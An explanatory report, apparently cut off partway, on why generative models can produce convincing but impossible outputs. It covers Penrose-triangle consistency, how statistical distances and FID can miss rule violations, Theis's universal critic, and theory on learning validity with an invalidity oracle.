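# Plausibility versus realism in generative models: why convincing outputs can be impossible

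## What is the difference between looking real and being possible?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from examples and then produce new things of the same kind, such as pictures, videos, tables of records or simulated particle collisions. People tend to judge the results by how real they look, but looking real and being possible are separate properties. A street scene can pass for a photograph even though one pole's shadow lies on the wrong side, and a sales table can look like a company's records even though one order arrived before the customer placed it.

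The standard example of something that looks real but is impossible is the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three straight beams that form a triangle, each meeting the next at a right angle. The Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew it in 1934, and the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and his son, the mathematician Roger Penrose, came up with it independently in the 1950s. If any one corner is covered, the rest shows an ordinary object that a carpenter could build. The whole triangle is impossible because the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and three right angles make 270. *The six blinds and the elephant* (2023) describes the figure as having three consistent partial views, each covering at most two corners, but no consistent view that covers all three.

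Roger Penrose gave a more general argument in 1992, which *Cohomology of Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (2016) adapts into a proof that the triangle cannot exist. It goes roughly like this. Cut the drawing into three overlapping pieces, one around each corner. Each piece shows a buildable object, but a flat picture leaves open how far away the object is, since a small thing nearby and a large thing far off can look the same. Now take a point on the beam that pieces 1 and 2 share. Piece 1, at whatever size the builder happened to make it, puts that point at some distance from the eye, and piece 2 puts it at another. Call the ratio of the two distances $d_{12}$. To make the pieces join, the builder has to resize them by factors $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ until the distances agree, which requires $d_{12} = q_2/q_1$, and likewise $d_{23} = q_3/q_2$ and $d_{31} = q_1/q_3$. Multiply the three ratios and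 the factors cancel, so a real object can fit the drawing only if

$$d_{12}\, d_{23}\, d_{31} = 1.$$

For the Penrose triangle, the product is not 1. Resizing can fix any two of the joins, but then the third fails. The inconsistency is in the loop as a whole, so checking one corner at a time would not reveal it. *Impossible by Degrees* (2026) expresses this argument in terms of cohomology, the branch of mathematics that measures what prevents locally consistent pieces from forming a consistent whole.

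A picture of a Penrose triangle can be a photograph of a real object. A sculpture by Brian McKay and Ahmad Abas in East Perth, Western Australia, looks exactly like the triangle from one particular spot, but from anywhere else you can see that the beams do not close up. The impossibility therefore lies in what the picture depicts on its ordinary reading, which is three straight beams that really meet at three corners. It does not lie in the pixels, since any arrangement of pixels can exist. An output is "semantically impossible" when it depicts or states something that no state of affairs in the domain could fit. The domain matters because a solid Penrose triangle could exist in some three-dimensional spaces that loop back on themselves, though not in ordinary space.

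### What a generative model learns

Suppose a camera with a narrow lens sits on a roof in Madrid, facing due north, and takes a picture every minute. Pictures of parked cars on a dry street are common, and pictures of a parade are rare. The data distribution gives the probability that a real process, here the camera and the street, produces each example. Its support is the set of examples with probability above zero.

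The sun never crosses the northern sky of Madrid at that angle, so a picture with the sun above the rooftops lies outside the support. But the picture breaks no rule of optics or astronomy, and a camera facing south could take one like it on any clear day. It therefore belongs to the valid set, which contains every output that meets all the conditions, or rules, of the domain, including outputs that never occur in the data. A picture of two neighbouring lamp posts, lit only by the sun, with one shadow falling toward the camera and the other falling away from it, is outside the valid set because no camera could take it without breaking those rules.

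If the records contain no errors, the training examples are a small part of the support, and the support is part of the valid set. A generative model learns its own distribution from the training examples alone, and its developers want that distribution to be close to the data's. That aim does not keep the model's outputs inside the valid set. The model's violation rate is the share of its outputs that fall outside the valid set because they break at least one stated rule. Formal measures of similarity between the two distributions do not use the valid set.

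Most video generators and many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to real pictures, in amounts from slight to overwhelming, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many small steps until a clean picture remains. A written prompt steers the estimate at every step. All regions of the picture sharpen together, and the basic procedure never checks the picture against any rules.

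Language models, and some generators of images and tables, work by next-token prediction. A token is a small unit of output, such as a fragment of a word, a code for a patch of an image, or an entry in a table. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, the program draws one, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, $p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2)$ and so on. The basic procedure never revises a token. If an invoice gives its total at the top, the line items generated later have to add up to that total, and whether they do depends on how well the learned probabilities capture addition.

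### Four combinations

An output is plausible if it looks real or passes a statistical comparison with real data. Plausible and implausible outputs can each represent something that could or couldn't exist, which gives four combinations.

| | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A sharp picture of a dog asleep on a sofa | A sharp picture of a street in which a pole's shadow points toward the sun |
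| **Not plausible** | A genuine photograph of a hand with six complete fingers | A smeared video clip in which a walker's leg passes through a bench |

Something possible can look wrong because it is rare. Some people are born with six fingers, but viewers have learned that image generators make mistakes with hands, so many would call a real photograph of a six-fingered hand a fake.

In computer graphics, obeying the laws of optics is not enough to make an image look real. Physically based rendering uses an idealised form of those laws to calculate how light would travel through a modelled scene, but the results still tend to look like computer graphics. *GeRM* (2026) presents a model for turning such renderings into convincing photographs. The paper treats renderings and photographs as different distributions of images, with a persistent gap between them. Users of the model can choose how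 much physical consistency to keep and how much photographic look to add.

Outputs in the upper-right cell are dangerous because they look real, so their appearance doesn't warn viewers that they are impossible. In the lower right, a viewer who rejects the clip because it is smeared also rejects the impossible leg, even without noticing it.

### Four kinds of impossibility

"Cannot" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that each rule something out, all apparently true but for different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. A chess player cannot castle while in check, because the rules of chess forbid it. Generated outputs go wrong in these ways too, and in one more that the list omits.

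An output is logically or definitionally impossible when it conflicts with the meanings of words, logic or mathematics. Examples include a table row that lists a customer as both divorced and never married, an invoice whose total differs from the sum of its lines, and, assuming ordinary geometry, the Penrose triangle. Checking for this kind of impossibility requires only the output and the definitions.

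A stone that falls upward is physically impossible because a law of nature rules it out, though its description contains no contradiction. Philosophers call anything free of contradiction logically possible, and call it naturally possible only if it also fits the laws of nature as they are. Many philosophers hold that the laws could have been different, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though others deny it. This dispute hardly matters for judging a generated video, because the video is supposed to show the world with its actual laws. A checker does need to know the setting, because a floating cup is impossible in a kitchen but routine in an orbiting spacecraft.

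We sometimes need evidence to know the rules that determine what is possible. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths cannot be discovered by reasoning alone. The usual example is that gold has atomic number 79. A substance with a different number would not be gold, but it took empirical science to discover gold's number. If Kripke is right, a model that generates a data sheet for gold with atomic number 78 has described something impossible in a very strong sense, but a reader who knew only the meanings of the words could not find the error.

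Structural impossibility comes from how a kind of thing is built, its anatomy or its mechanism. Two gears meshed side by side cannot both turn clockwise. A healthy human forearm does not bend in the middle. Many of these cases reduce to physics, but people know them as facts about gears and arms, and they are harder to state without exceptions. "A hand has five fingers" describes most hands, but as a rule it would reject the genuine photograph in the table above. A safer rule would be that the number of fingers stays the same while the hand turns.

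An output is conventionally impossible when it breaks rules that people made and could change, such as a chess diagram with two white kings or a cheque dated 31 February. These rules apply only when the output is supposed to be a chess position or a valid cheque. A picture of a board with two white kings can still be a good picture of carved wood, even though it doesn't show a valid chess position.

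### What is merely unseen, false or surreal

The encyclopedia's list also includes the sentence that one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Here "cannot" describes the state of engineering. A generated video of such a flight shows something unseen, like the sun in the Madrid camera's pictures, but the lack of examples does not make it impossible. Anyone who judges by data can easily confuse the two, because neither impossible events nor possible events that have never happened appear in the data.

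An output can look real and show something possible but still be false. For example, a convincing photograph might show two presidents shaking hands when they have never met. Every shadow and finger looks right, and the meeting could have happened, so showing that the picture is false takes outside evidence, such as the presidents' diaries. A detective who concludes that Fred cannot be the killer is using "cannot" in this sense. The evidence rules Fred out, although nothing about him or the world made it impossible for him to be the killer. A picture that shows something impossible is not a faithful record of any event, but the absence of anything impossible is no evidence that the event took place.

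Some pictures break the rules because a user asked for it. A user who requests melting clocks has changed the domain, so the clocks are not an error, but other rules usually still apply. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests interactive world models, which are video generators that predict the next frames from the previous ones and a user's commands. Its physical scores measure whether a generated world obeys its "declared physical rules". One of its 289 test cases is a surreal landscape with a brass robot among dripping clocks. The benchmark still grades this scene on collisions, such as whether the robot's arm passes through a clock, and on the tracks the robot should leave, how things deform and how the robot moves.

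### How the words vary

Researchers do not agree on terms for this distinction. *Image Visual Realism*, by Fan, Ng and colleagues, defines visual realism as the extent to which an image appears to people to be a photo rather than computer generated, so "realism" there refers only to appearance. *3D Scene Generation* (2025), a survey of programs that generate three-dimensional scenes, scores each method from 1 to 5 on "realism" and separately on "physical plausibility", which it ties closely to whether a physics simulator could run the scene. It finds that methods built on images and video achieve visual realism but struggle with hard constraints. *A Taxonomy of Six Perceptual Cues Underlying Photorealism in 3D-Rendered Architectural Scenes* includes studies of whether images "appeared realistic, plausible, believable as material", where "plausible" also refers to appearance.

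WBench combines both properties in one measure, "visual plausibility", which Ying and colleagues define as whether a video is visually realistic and physically reasonable, and file under physics. They had three trained annotators rate each of about 6,000 generated videos from 1 to 5, then trained a vision-language model to predict the average rating, with a correlation of 0.92. But a low rating could come from a distorted face or from a ball that falls the wrong way, and the rating doesn't show which. A second measure, "causal fidelity", tests rules more directly by checking whether objects persist and whether effects have causes. Across nine text-driven generators, visual plausibility varies by less than 5 points out of 100, while causal fidelity ranges from 62.7 to 83.3.

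The choice of definition also affects what the benchmark can show. Across all 20 models, the physical score correlates strongly with video quality ($r = 0.84$), which Ying and colleagues interpret as a sign that physical correctness comes from rich general training. They may be right, but half of the physical score is a measure that includes appearance by definition, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. Even the stricter half makes some allowance for appearance. In grading human motion, a "brief extra finger" should not weigh heavily if the movement is natural, even though no real hand can gain and then lose a finger.

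Ferwerda (2003), in *Three Varieties of Realism in Computer Graphics*, made a clearer division between physical realism, photorealism and functional realism. An image is physically realistic if it gives the eye the same stimulation as the scene would. It is photorealistic if it produces the same visual response as the scene, according to *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism* (2025). *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment* (2026) reports this criterion as being indistinguishable from a photograph, which is close but not quite the same. An image is functionally realistic if it conveys the same information as the scene, as a good assembly diagram does even though nobody would mistake it for the real object.

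Photorealism in this sense means looking plausible to the eye. The other two kinds of realism are harder to apply to image generators. Ferwerda was writing about images of scenes that someone had already modelled, so an image could be compared with its scene. An image generator normally starts from a prompt and noise, without a modelled scene, so the question becomes whether the scene in the picture could exist.

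From here on, "plausible" keeps its earlier meaning, and "realistic" means obeying the rules of the domain. The formal word for a single output that obeys those rules is "valid". The street with the wrong shadow is therefore plausible but unrealistic, even if it looks like a photograph. Many papers use "physical plausibility" to mean what this report calls realism with respect to physical rules.

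## Can statistical similarity rule out impossible outputs?

Generative models learn to imitate data. If a model regularly breaks rules that the data follow, whether this shows up as a statistical difference depends on which statistics are compared.

Suppose a manager assigns Ann, Ben and Carl to two teams by tossing a fair coin for each of them, then records "yes" or "no" for whether each pair is on different teams. The number of "yes" answers is always even, because it is zero if all three are on the same team and two if one is separated from the others. Three "yes" answers would need a third team. Now suppose a generator produces all eight combinations of answers equally often, including the impossible ones.

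| Answers (Ann–Ben, Ben–Carl, Ann–Carl) | Status | Share of real records | Share of generated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-no-no, yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes | Possible | 1/4 each | 1/8 each |
| yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no, no-no-yes | Impossible | 0 | 1/8 each |

Half of the generator's records are impossible. Yet in both the real and the generated records, each question gets a "yes" half the time, and for any two questions, each of the four pairs of answers appears a quarter of the time. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, every answer has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and every pair of answers has covariance 0. The kind of Fréchet distance common in image evaluation compares two collections only by their means and covariances, so it is exactly zero here.

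The error appears only when someone looks at all three answers together, as with the Penrose triangle. In fact the rule has the same form. Score "same team" as 1 and "different teams" as −1, and a record is possible only if the three scores multiply to 1. Longer rules of this kind, known as parity rules, are harder still to detect. With twenty yes/no attributes, a generator that picks every combination equally often matches every statistic that involves nineteen or fewer of them, and half its outputs are still invalid. (Researchers also use parity rules as training tasks, to see what generators learn.)

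A similar gap arises in lossy compression, which shrinks files by discarding detail and then has to fill in something convincing. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) discusses a "per-symbol" standard, under which each symbol of the output must have the right probabilities on its own. A program imitating fair coin tosses would meet that standard if it printed only 010101… or 101010…, each half the time.

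### What a complete match would guarantee

Matching the whole distribution is a much stronger condition. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outputs. The real process assigns probability zero to the set of all invalid outputs, so a model's violation rate cannot exceed its total variation distance from the real process, and is zero if that distance is zero.

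To see what happens just short of a perfect match, let $p$ be the real distribution and suppose the model's distribution is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, r,$$

where $r$ produces only invalid outputs. In other words, the model imitates the real process perfectly most of the time, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it produces something impossible. The total variation distance is then $\varepsilon$. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, takes examples from one distribution and averages the logarithm of how much more probable they are under that distribution than under the other. Every real example has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,p(x)$ under the model, so

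$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(x)} = -\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.01. For the same model, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite, because it averages over the model's outputs, and some of those have probability zero under $p$, which leads to division by zero.

Next-token models train on the smaller divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Training raises the probability of real examples, and this divergence is the model's average shortfall from the best possible score. Impossible outputs never appear among real examples, so they increase the divergence only by taking probability away from possible outputs. For a picture made of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.01 is only 0.00001 per token, which would be easy to miss in a training log. A service using that model to generate a million pictures a day would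 produce about 10,000 impossible ones.

A small divergence does limit how often a model produces invalid outputs. Whatever its errors look like, its violation rate $v$ satisfies $v \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$, because any probability it assigns to invalid outputs must come from valid ones. But nobody can calculate this bound for photographs, since nobody has a formula for $p$, and finite training data prevent the model from matching $p$ exactly anyway.

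A large distance doesn't imply many violations either. A generator that always produced "no, no, no" would never break the two-team rule, but its total variation distance from the real records would be 3/4. The generator that produces impossible records half the time is at a distance of only 1/2, so anyone choosing between them by total variation would pick the one that breaks the rule.

Total variation also determines how well an observer can tell real outputs from generated ones. If an observer sees one output that is equally likely to be real or generated, the best possible success rate at identifying which it is is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints* (2025) points out that when the distance is very small, the observer does little better than a coin toss. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the rate is 50.5%, even for an observer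 who knows every rule. This rate is an average over all outputs, and 99 in 100 generated outputs break no rule. The same observer would be certain that an output from the remaining 1% was generated. In a batch of 300 generated outputs, there is a 95% chance that at least one is impossible.

### Why a high probability does not make an output realistic

A person looking at a picture usually has only that picture, with no distribution to compare. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Lucas Theis (2024) looks for a function that gives a single output a low score if it is realistic and a high score if it is not. Theis calls an output realistic if it is a plausible sample of some distribution $P$. A scanned handwritten digit is unrealistic if $P$ describes natural photographs but realistic if $P$ describes scanned digits. This definition is statistical, and how far realism in this sense overlaps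 with obeying rules is a separate question.

The probability of the output under $P$, the obvious candidate for such a score, can be highest for an output that looks wrong. Theis's counterexample is a program that simulates tosses of a very slightly biased coin. If the chance of heads is 0.501 and the program makes 1,000 tosses, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. That sequence is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 500 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a bug.

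Measuring the probability of a well-chosen feature of the output, such as the number of heads, would expose that bug, but counting heads would miss a sequence that alternates strictly between heads and tails. One could add a test for alternation, and then more tests for other suspicious patterns. But every individual sequence has roughly the same tiny probability, so a set of tests that included one for each specific sequence would reject every sequence.

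Continuous data pose an extra difficulty because their probability density depends on how they are represented. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, whose density is highest near zero. Replacing each value $x$ with $e^{-x}$ keeps all the information but makes the density uniform.

A problem like the coin-toss one occurs in real image models. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers diffusion models towards the outputs with the highest probability under the model. The results looked like cartoons or blurred pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. They also blurred test photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, made up of 192 photographs at seven levels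 of blur, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, as measured by its compressed file size. Including several levels of blur probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among ordinary photographs.

Real photographs can also differ in the probability a model gives them. When *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) plotted the probabilities that a model gave to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, the greyscale ones formed a separate peak at much higher probabilities than the colour ones. Greyscale photographs are simpler to predict, but they are no more real than colour ones.

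If the most probable outputs are odd, one alternative is to require typicality, meaning that an output is about as probable as an ordinary sample. In a long random sequence, $-\log_2 P(x)$ is almost always close to its average, the entropy, so a sequence counts as typical if the two are close. Theis objects that for a fair coin the two are equal for every sequence. The sequences 0000000000 and 1100010100 have the same probability, so both are typical, and so is a run of a million heads. For an image made of independent Gaussian noise, typicality fixes little more than the overall contrast. An image could pass even if its neighbouring pixels were strongly related, which independent noise would not produce.

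Theis argues that both measures are unsuitable because they give the probability of $x$ assuming that it came from $P$, when the goal is to find out whether it did.

### A critic that considers every alternative

Deciding whether an output came from $P$ requires some idea of where else it might have come from. A thousand heads in a row is suspicious because "always print heads" is such a simple alternative explanation. Theis turns this into a formula using algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly programs can describe data:

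$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x).$$

Here $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The first term is the number of bits an ideal code based on $P$ would use for $x$. Theis calls $U$ a universal critic. A high score means that $x$ has a much shorter description than it should have if it came from $P$.

For 1,000 fair tosses, the first term is 1,000 whatever the sequence. A program that prints a thousand heads might take 100 bits, which gives a score of about 900, and the alternating sequence scores nearly as high. An ordinary random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its score is around zero. False alarms, in which a genuine sample gets a high score, are rare. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) defines a critic as any score $\delta$ for which the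 average of $2^{\delta(x)}$ over genuine samples is at most 1. $U$ meets this definition, so a genuine sample scores 20 or more at most about once in a million times.

The same critic covers tests nobody has thought of. In a long run of $n$ fair tosses, the longest streak of heads is close to $\log_2 n$, or about 10 in 1,000 tosses. People who try to write down random tosses make their streaks too short. Hamdi and colleagues show that a process can imitate this by tossing fairly but cutting off every streak at a maximum length that grows very slowly with $n$. The frequencies of all short patterns then approach the right values, but a test of the longest streak eventually detects the process. A sequence with a low universal score has to pass the streak test and every other computable test of this kind.

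No program can calculate $K(x)$ for every $x$. To find the shortest program that prints $x$, one would have to try all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which (the halting problem). However, any file compressor gives an upper limit on $K$, so one can use the compressed file size instead. Theis cites Serrà and colleagues (2020), who did this with the PNG image format. Image models had been giving higher probability to pictures from unfamiliar collections than to the kind they had trained on, and correcting for compressed size almost eliminated the problem. This is encouraging for spotting outliers, but PNG compression cannot use a rule about shadows or team membership.

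If someone could calculate $U$ with the true distribution as $P$, a low score would mean that the output obeys the rules, because an impossible output has $P(x) = 0$, which makes the score infinite. But the score is also infinite for the Madrid camera's picture of the sun above the rooftops, which is valid but lies outside the support of $P$. The critic measures membership of $P$, so it rejects some valid outputs along with all the impossible ones.

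In practice $P$ would have to be a learned model, as Theis suggests, and then even the first half of this fails. If $P$ is the generator that produces all eight team records equally often, each record takes three bits to encode, whether it is possible or not. A list of 1,000 generated records takes 3,000 bits and has no shorter description, so it scores about zero. A list of 1,000 real records also takes 3,000 bits under this $P$, but anyone who knows the rule can describe it in about 2,000, because the first two answers determine the third, so it scores about 1,000. The critic would therefore reject the real records and accept the generated ones, half of which are impossible.

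A critic can also judge outputs one at a time or in batches. A generator that has memorised its training photographs passes when they are judged one at a time, which Theis considers the correct result, since nobody could tell one such photograph from a new one. A generator that always returns the same good photograph would fail once the critic saw several outputs together. Hamdi and Gündüz describe batches as a bridge between judging single outputs and comparing distributions, because inspecting an enormous batch amounts to inspecting the distribution itself. The choice matters less for impossible outputs, since one output is enough to establish a violation if the checker knows the rule.

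### What happens when a generator optimises the score

In practice, critics are usually neural networks. Training a generative adversarial network alternates between adjusting the critic to separate real examples from generated ones and adjusting the generator to produce examples the critic classifies as real. The best critic for a given generator compares the probability of $x$ under that generator with its probability under the real distribution, so a critic that is best for one generator may no longer be best once the generator changes.

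Theis argues that detecting flaws is much easier than providing a target for optimisation. A detector can succeed by recognising only the flaws that existing generators tend to produce, whereas a target has to give a poor score to every unrealistic output that an optimiser might reach. Because the optimiser searches for better scores, it will move towards any unrealistic outputs that the target wrongly scores well. These errors often stay hidden until someone starts optimising.

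The most widely used score for image generators provides a vivid example. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, passes each image through Inception-v3, a neural network trained to recognise objects, and keeps a list of numbers called features, usually 2,048 of them. It then compares the features of a set of real images with those of a set of generated images. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, write it as

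$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real features, $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those of the generated features, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. If both sets of features followed Gaussian distributions, this would be a true squared distance between them. They generally don't, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for such a distance.

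This is the same calculation that gave zero for the team records, except that it uses learned features instead of the raw answers. Each feature can depend on many parts of a picture at once. If one responded to mismatched shadows, its mean would shift, changing the FID. Jia and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the features help this much. Training for recognition teaches a network to ignore differences in texture, sharpness and local coherence, since it should still recognize a dog in a bad photograph. The network then averages its features over the whole picture, which blurs information about where things are.

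In *What FID Hides*, Hao Chen (2026) tested how well unrealistic images could score on FID. Chen used gradient descent to adjust 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features came close to those of a reference set from ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 that held-out real ImageNet photographs scored against the same reference set. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the optimised images scored 31.1 and the real ones 76.0.

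Real photographs score as badly as 58.6 only because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. In another of Chen's comparisons, the FID between two sets of real images fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set to 1.99 with 25,000. But even with a larger sample, FID can't distinguish between distributions that have the same mean and covariance. Chen also constructed artificial features that fell into two clumps but had the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and their FID was almost the same as the real images' at both sample sizes (24.5 and 2.00). The paper also proves that for any distribution with some variation, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance.

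Chen designed the noise experiment as a stress test, partly to make the case for a replacement metric called ZID, on which the noise scored much worse than the real photographs (17.2 against 0.86). Chen optimised the noise directly on the quantities in the FID formula, using the same reference set that was later used to score it. No ordinary generator trains that way, so the experiment is no evidence that models with a good FID tend to produce noise. When Chen gradually restricted the variety of faces that one generator could produce, FID rose steadily from 7.0 to 57.9, as it should. But the noise experiment does show that a good FID doesn't guarantee that images are plausible, let alone that the scenes in them are possible.

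Changing the formula changes which impossible outputs the metric misses. A common alternative, the kernel inception distance (KID), usually compares products of up to three features, so on the raw team records it would detect that three "yes" answers never occur together in the real data. But if there were a fourth attribute and an even number of the four had to be "yes", KID on the raw attributes would again be zero. In Chen's experiment, KID also rated the noise slightly better than the real photographs. Even in ordinary use, a lower FID doesn't always mean better pictures. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) traces part of this problem to the choice of real images for comparison, and finds that the problem persists with a newer feature network and with KID's type of distance.

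Other measures try to separate fidelity (how closely individual outputs resemble real data) from diversity (how much of the real data's range the outputs cover). In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) put six measures of each kind through simple tests with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. In one test especially relevant to broken rules, the real and artificial data differed greatly in one dimension and had identical distributions in all the others. None of the twelve measures responded properly, though two came close. Most of them rely on straight-line distances between data points, and Räisä and colleagues suspect that the many matching dimensions mask the one that is wrong. A shadow pointing the wrong way in an otherwise faultless street scene would be a similar kind of error. They conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a model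 is good in absolute terms, although some can still help compare models.

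## Can a model learn what is impossible from valid examples alone?

A combination missing from the training examples may be impossible or merely rare, and the examples alone don't show which. Statisticians call a missing combination a random zero, or sampling zero, if it could have occurred, and a structural zero if it cannot. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives a three-year-old at secondary school as an example of a structural zero. A program that makes synthetic records should fill in some of the random zeros and leave every structural zero empty. This is hard because many statistical models smooth the counts, which raises every empty cell in the table slightly above zero, including those for impossible combinations.

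Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, measured how large the gaps in a sample can be. They used South Korean travel survey records for 1,066,319 people, with 13 attributes for each person, such as age group, driving licence and way of commuting. A random 5% of these records contained only 30,820 (11.67%) of the 264,005 combinations of attributes in the full data, but these were mostly common ones and accounted for 56% of the people. A diffusion model trained on that 5% then generated as many people as the full data contained. The combinations it produced accounted for 83.8% of the real people, but 18.9% of the synthetic people had a combination that appeared nowhere in the full data.

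Tang and colleagues count all of that 18.9% as infeasible, but they did not check the combinations against any rules. Some of it is probably only rare, since the full data come from a survey of a much larger population. Even with a million records, they could not tell which missing combinations were impossible.

### Coverage against validity

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) begins with a model that can only spread its outputs evenly over a rectangle, while the valid points fill some other shape. For example, the shape could be an L with an area of 19, made of two strips that are each 10 units long and 1 wide and share a corner square. Standard training picks the model that gives the training examples the highest probability. A rectangle that leaves out even one example gives that example probability zero, so training picks the smallest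 rectangle that contains them all. With plenty of data, this is almost the whole 10-by-10 square, and about 81% of the model's outputs fall outside the L. A rectangle over one strip would never produce an invalid point, but it would miss 47% of the valid ones.

Adding more rectangles to the training data would not help, because none of them would be L-shaped. Trigram models, which choose each word using only the two words before it, had a similar problem. For decades these models gave real text much higher probability than many grammars designed by linguists did, but the text the models generated was typically nonsense.

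Hanneke and colleagues therefore judge a model $q$ on both coverage and validity. They measure coverage by a loss, the average of $\min(M, \log 1/q(x))$ over real examples $x$, where lower is better. Without the cap $M$, a model that gave zero probability to a single real example would have an infinite loss, so the one-strip rectangle could never be the best model. Validity is one minus the violation rate. The learner has to find a model whose loss is within $\varepsilon_1$ of that of the best fully valid model in the class, and whose violation rate is at most $\varepsilon_2$.

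The learner can consult an invalidity oracle, which is anything that can determine whether an output is invalid. For mathematical formulas, the oracle could be the program that typesets them, and for sentences it could be a person. Answers may be hard to get, so the number the learner needs is important.

A "proper" learner must return a model from the original class, such as a rectangle. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, however many valid examples it has, it can need exponentially many answers about what is valid as the number of dimensions grows. To illustrate their construction, suppose there are $d$ chemicals and each training example contains only one. The chemicals on a secret list of $d/3$ are safe to mix in any combination. Any mixture of fewer than $d/6$ chemicals is also safe, and every other mixture explodes. Each model in the class has its own list and includes each chemical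 on it in a mixture with probability one half, so the best valid model is the one with the secret list.

The training examples contain no information about that list. Questions about mixtures of fewer than $d/6$ chemicals, or of more than $d/3$, don't help either, because their answers are known in advance. A question about a mixture in between can eliminate at most one list from a large set of candidates that barely overlap. The set in the proof has $e^{d/216}$ members, which is only about 100 for 1,000 chemicals but more than $10^{20}$ for 10,000.

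Hanneke and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack, and give a simpler case. Every model in the class outputs 0 half the time and its own nonzero number the other half. The real data are always 0, and only one of the nonzero numbers is valid. A proper learner, which must choose a model from the class, has to find that number by asking whether each one is valid. A learner that can go outside the class can output 0 every time, which is always valid and covers the data perfectly.

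This freedom helps in general. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm for an "improper" learner, one that can return a model from outside the class:

1. Find the model in the class that best fits the valid examples while giving no probability to any output already known to be invalid.
2. Generate a batch of outputs from it and ask the oracle about each. If none is invalid, return this model.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and start again.
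4. If this goes on for too many rounds, choose one of the earlier models at random. Keep an output from it only if some later model could also have produced it, and replace any other output with a known valid one.

The last step works because the later models had to avoid more of the known invalid outputs, so they share few invalid outputs with the earlier model. The number of questions is of order $M^2 \log|Q| / (\varepsilon_1^2 \varepsilon_2)$, where $|Q|$ is the number of models in the class. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of models only doubles the number of questions. The theorem assumes a subroutine that carries out the first step, and that step could be very hard when the models are neural networks.

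The argument so far assumes a worst-case model class. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that if the class contains the true distribution, ordinary training can ensure validity without any oracle. For instance, if the valid points fill a rectangle, the smallest rectangle around the examples lies entirely inside it. More generally, because a small KL divergence limits the violation rate, a model with a violation rate of $\varepsilon_2$ must score worse on real examples than the true distribution does, and the difference becomes detectable after roughly $\log|Q|/\varepsilon_2$ examples.

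Rittler and Chaudhuri also consider a learner whose model class may not contain the true distribution, but who knows that the boundary of the valid set has a fairly simple form. This learner can train as usual, have the oracle label some of the model's outputs, learn the boundary from those labels and remove whatever falls outside it. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the complexity of the boundary, provided that models that fit the data well already produce valid outputs a reasonable share of the time.

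### Generation without feedback

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that has no oracle. In their game, an adversary picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates that the learner also has. The adversary reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen and is never told whether that string is valid. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the language.

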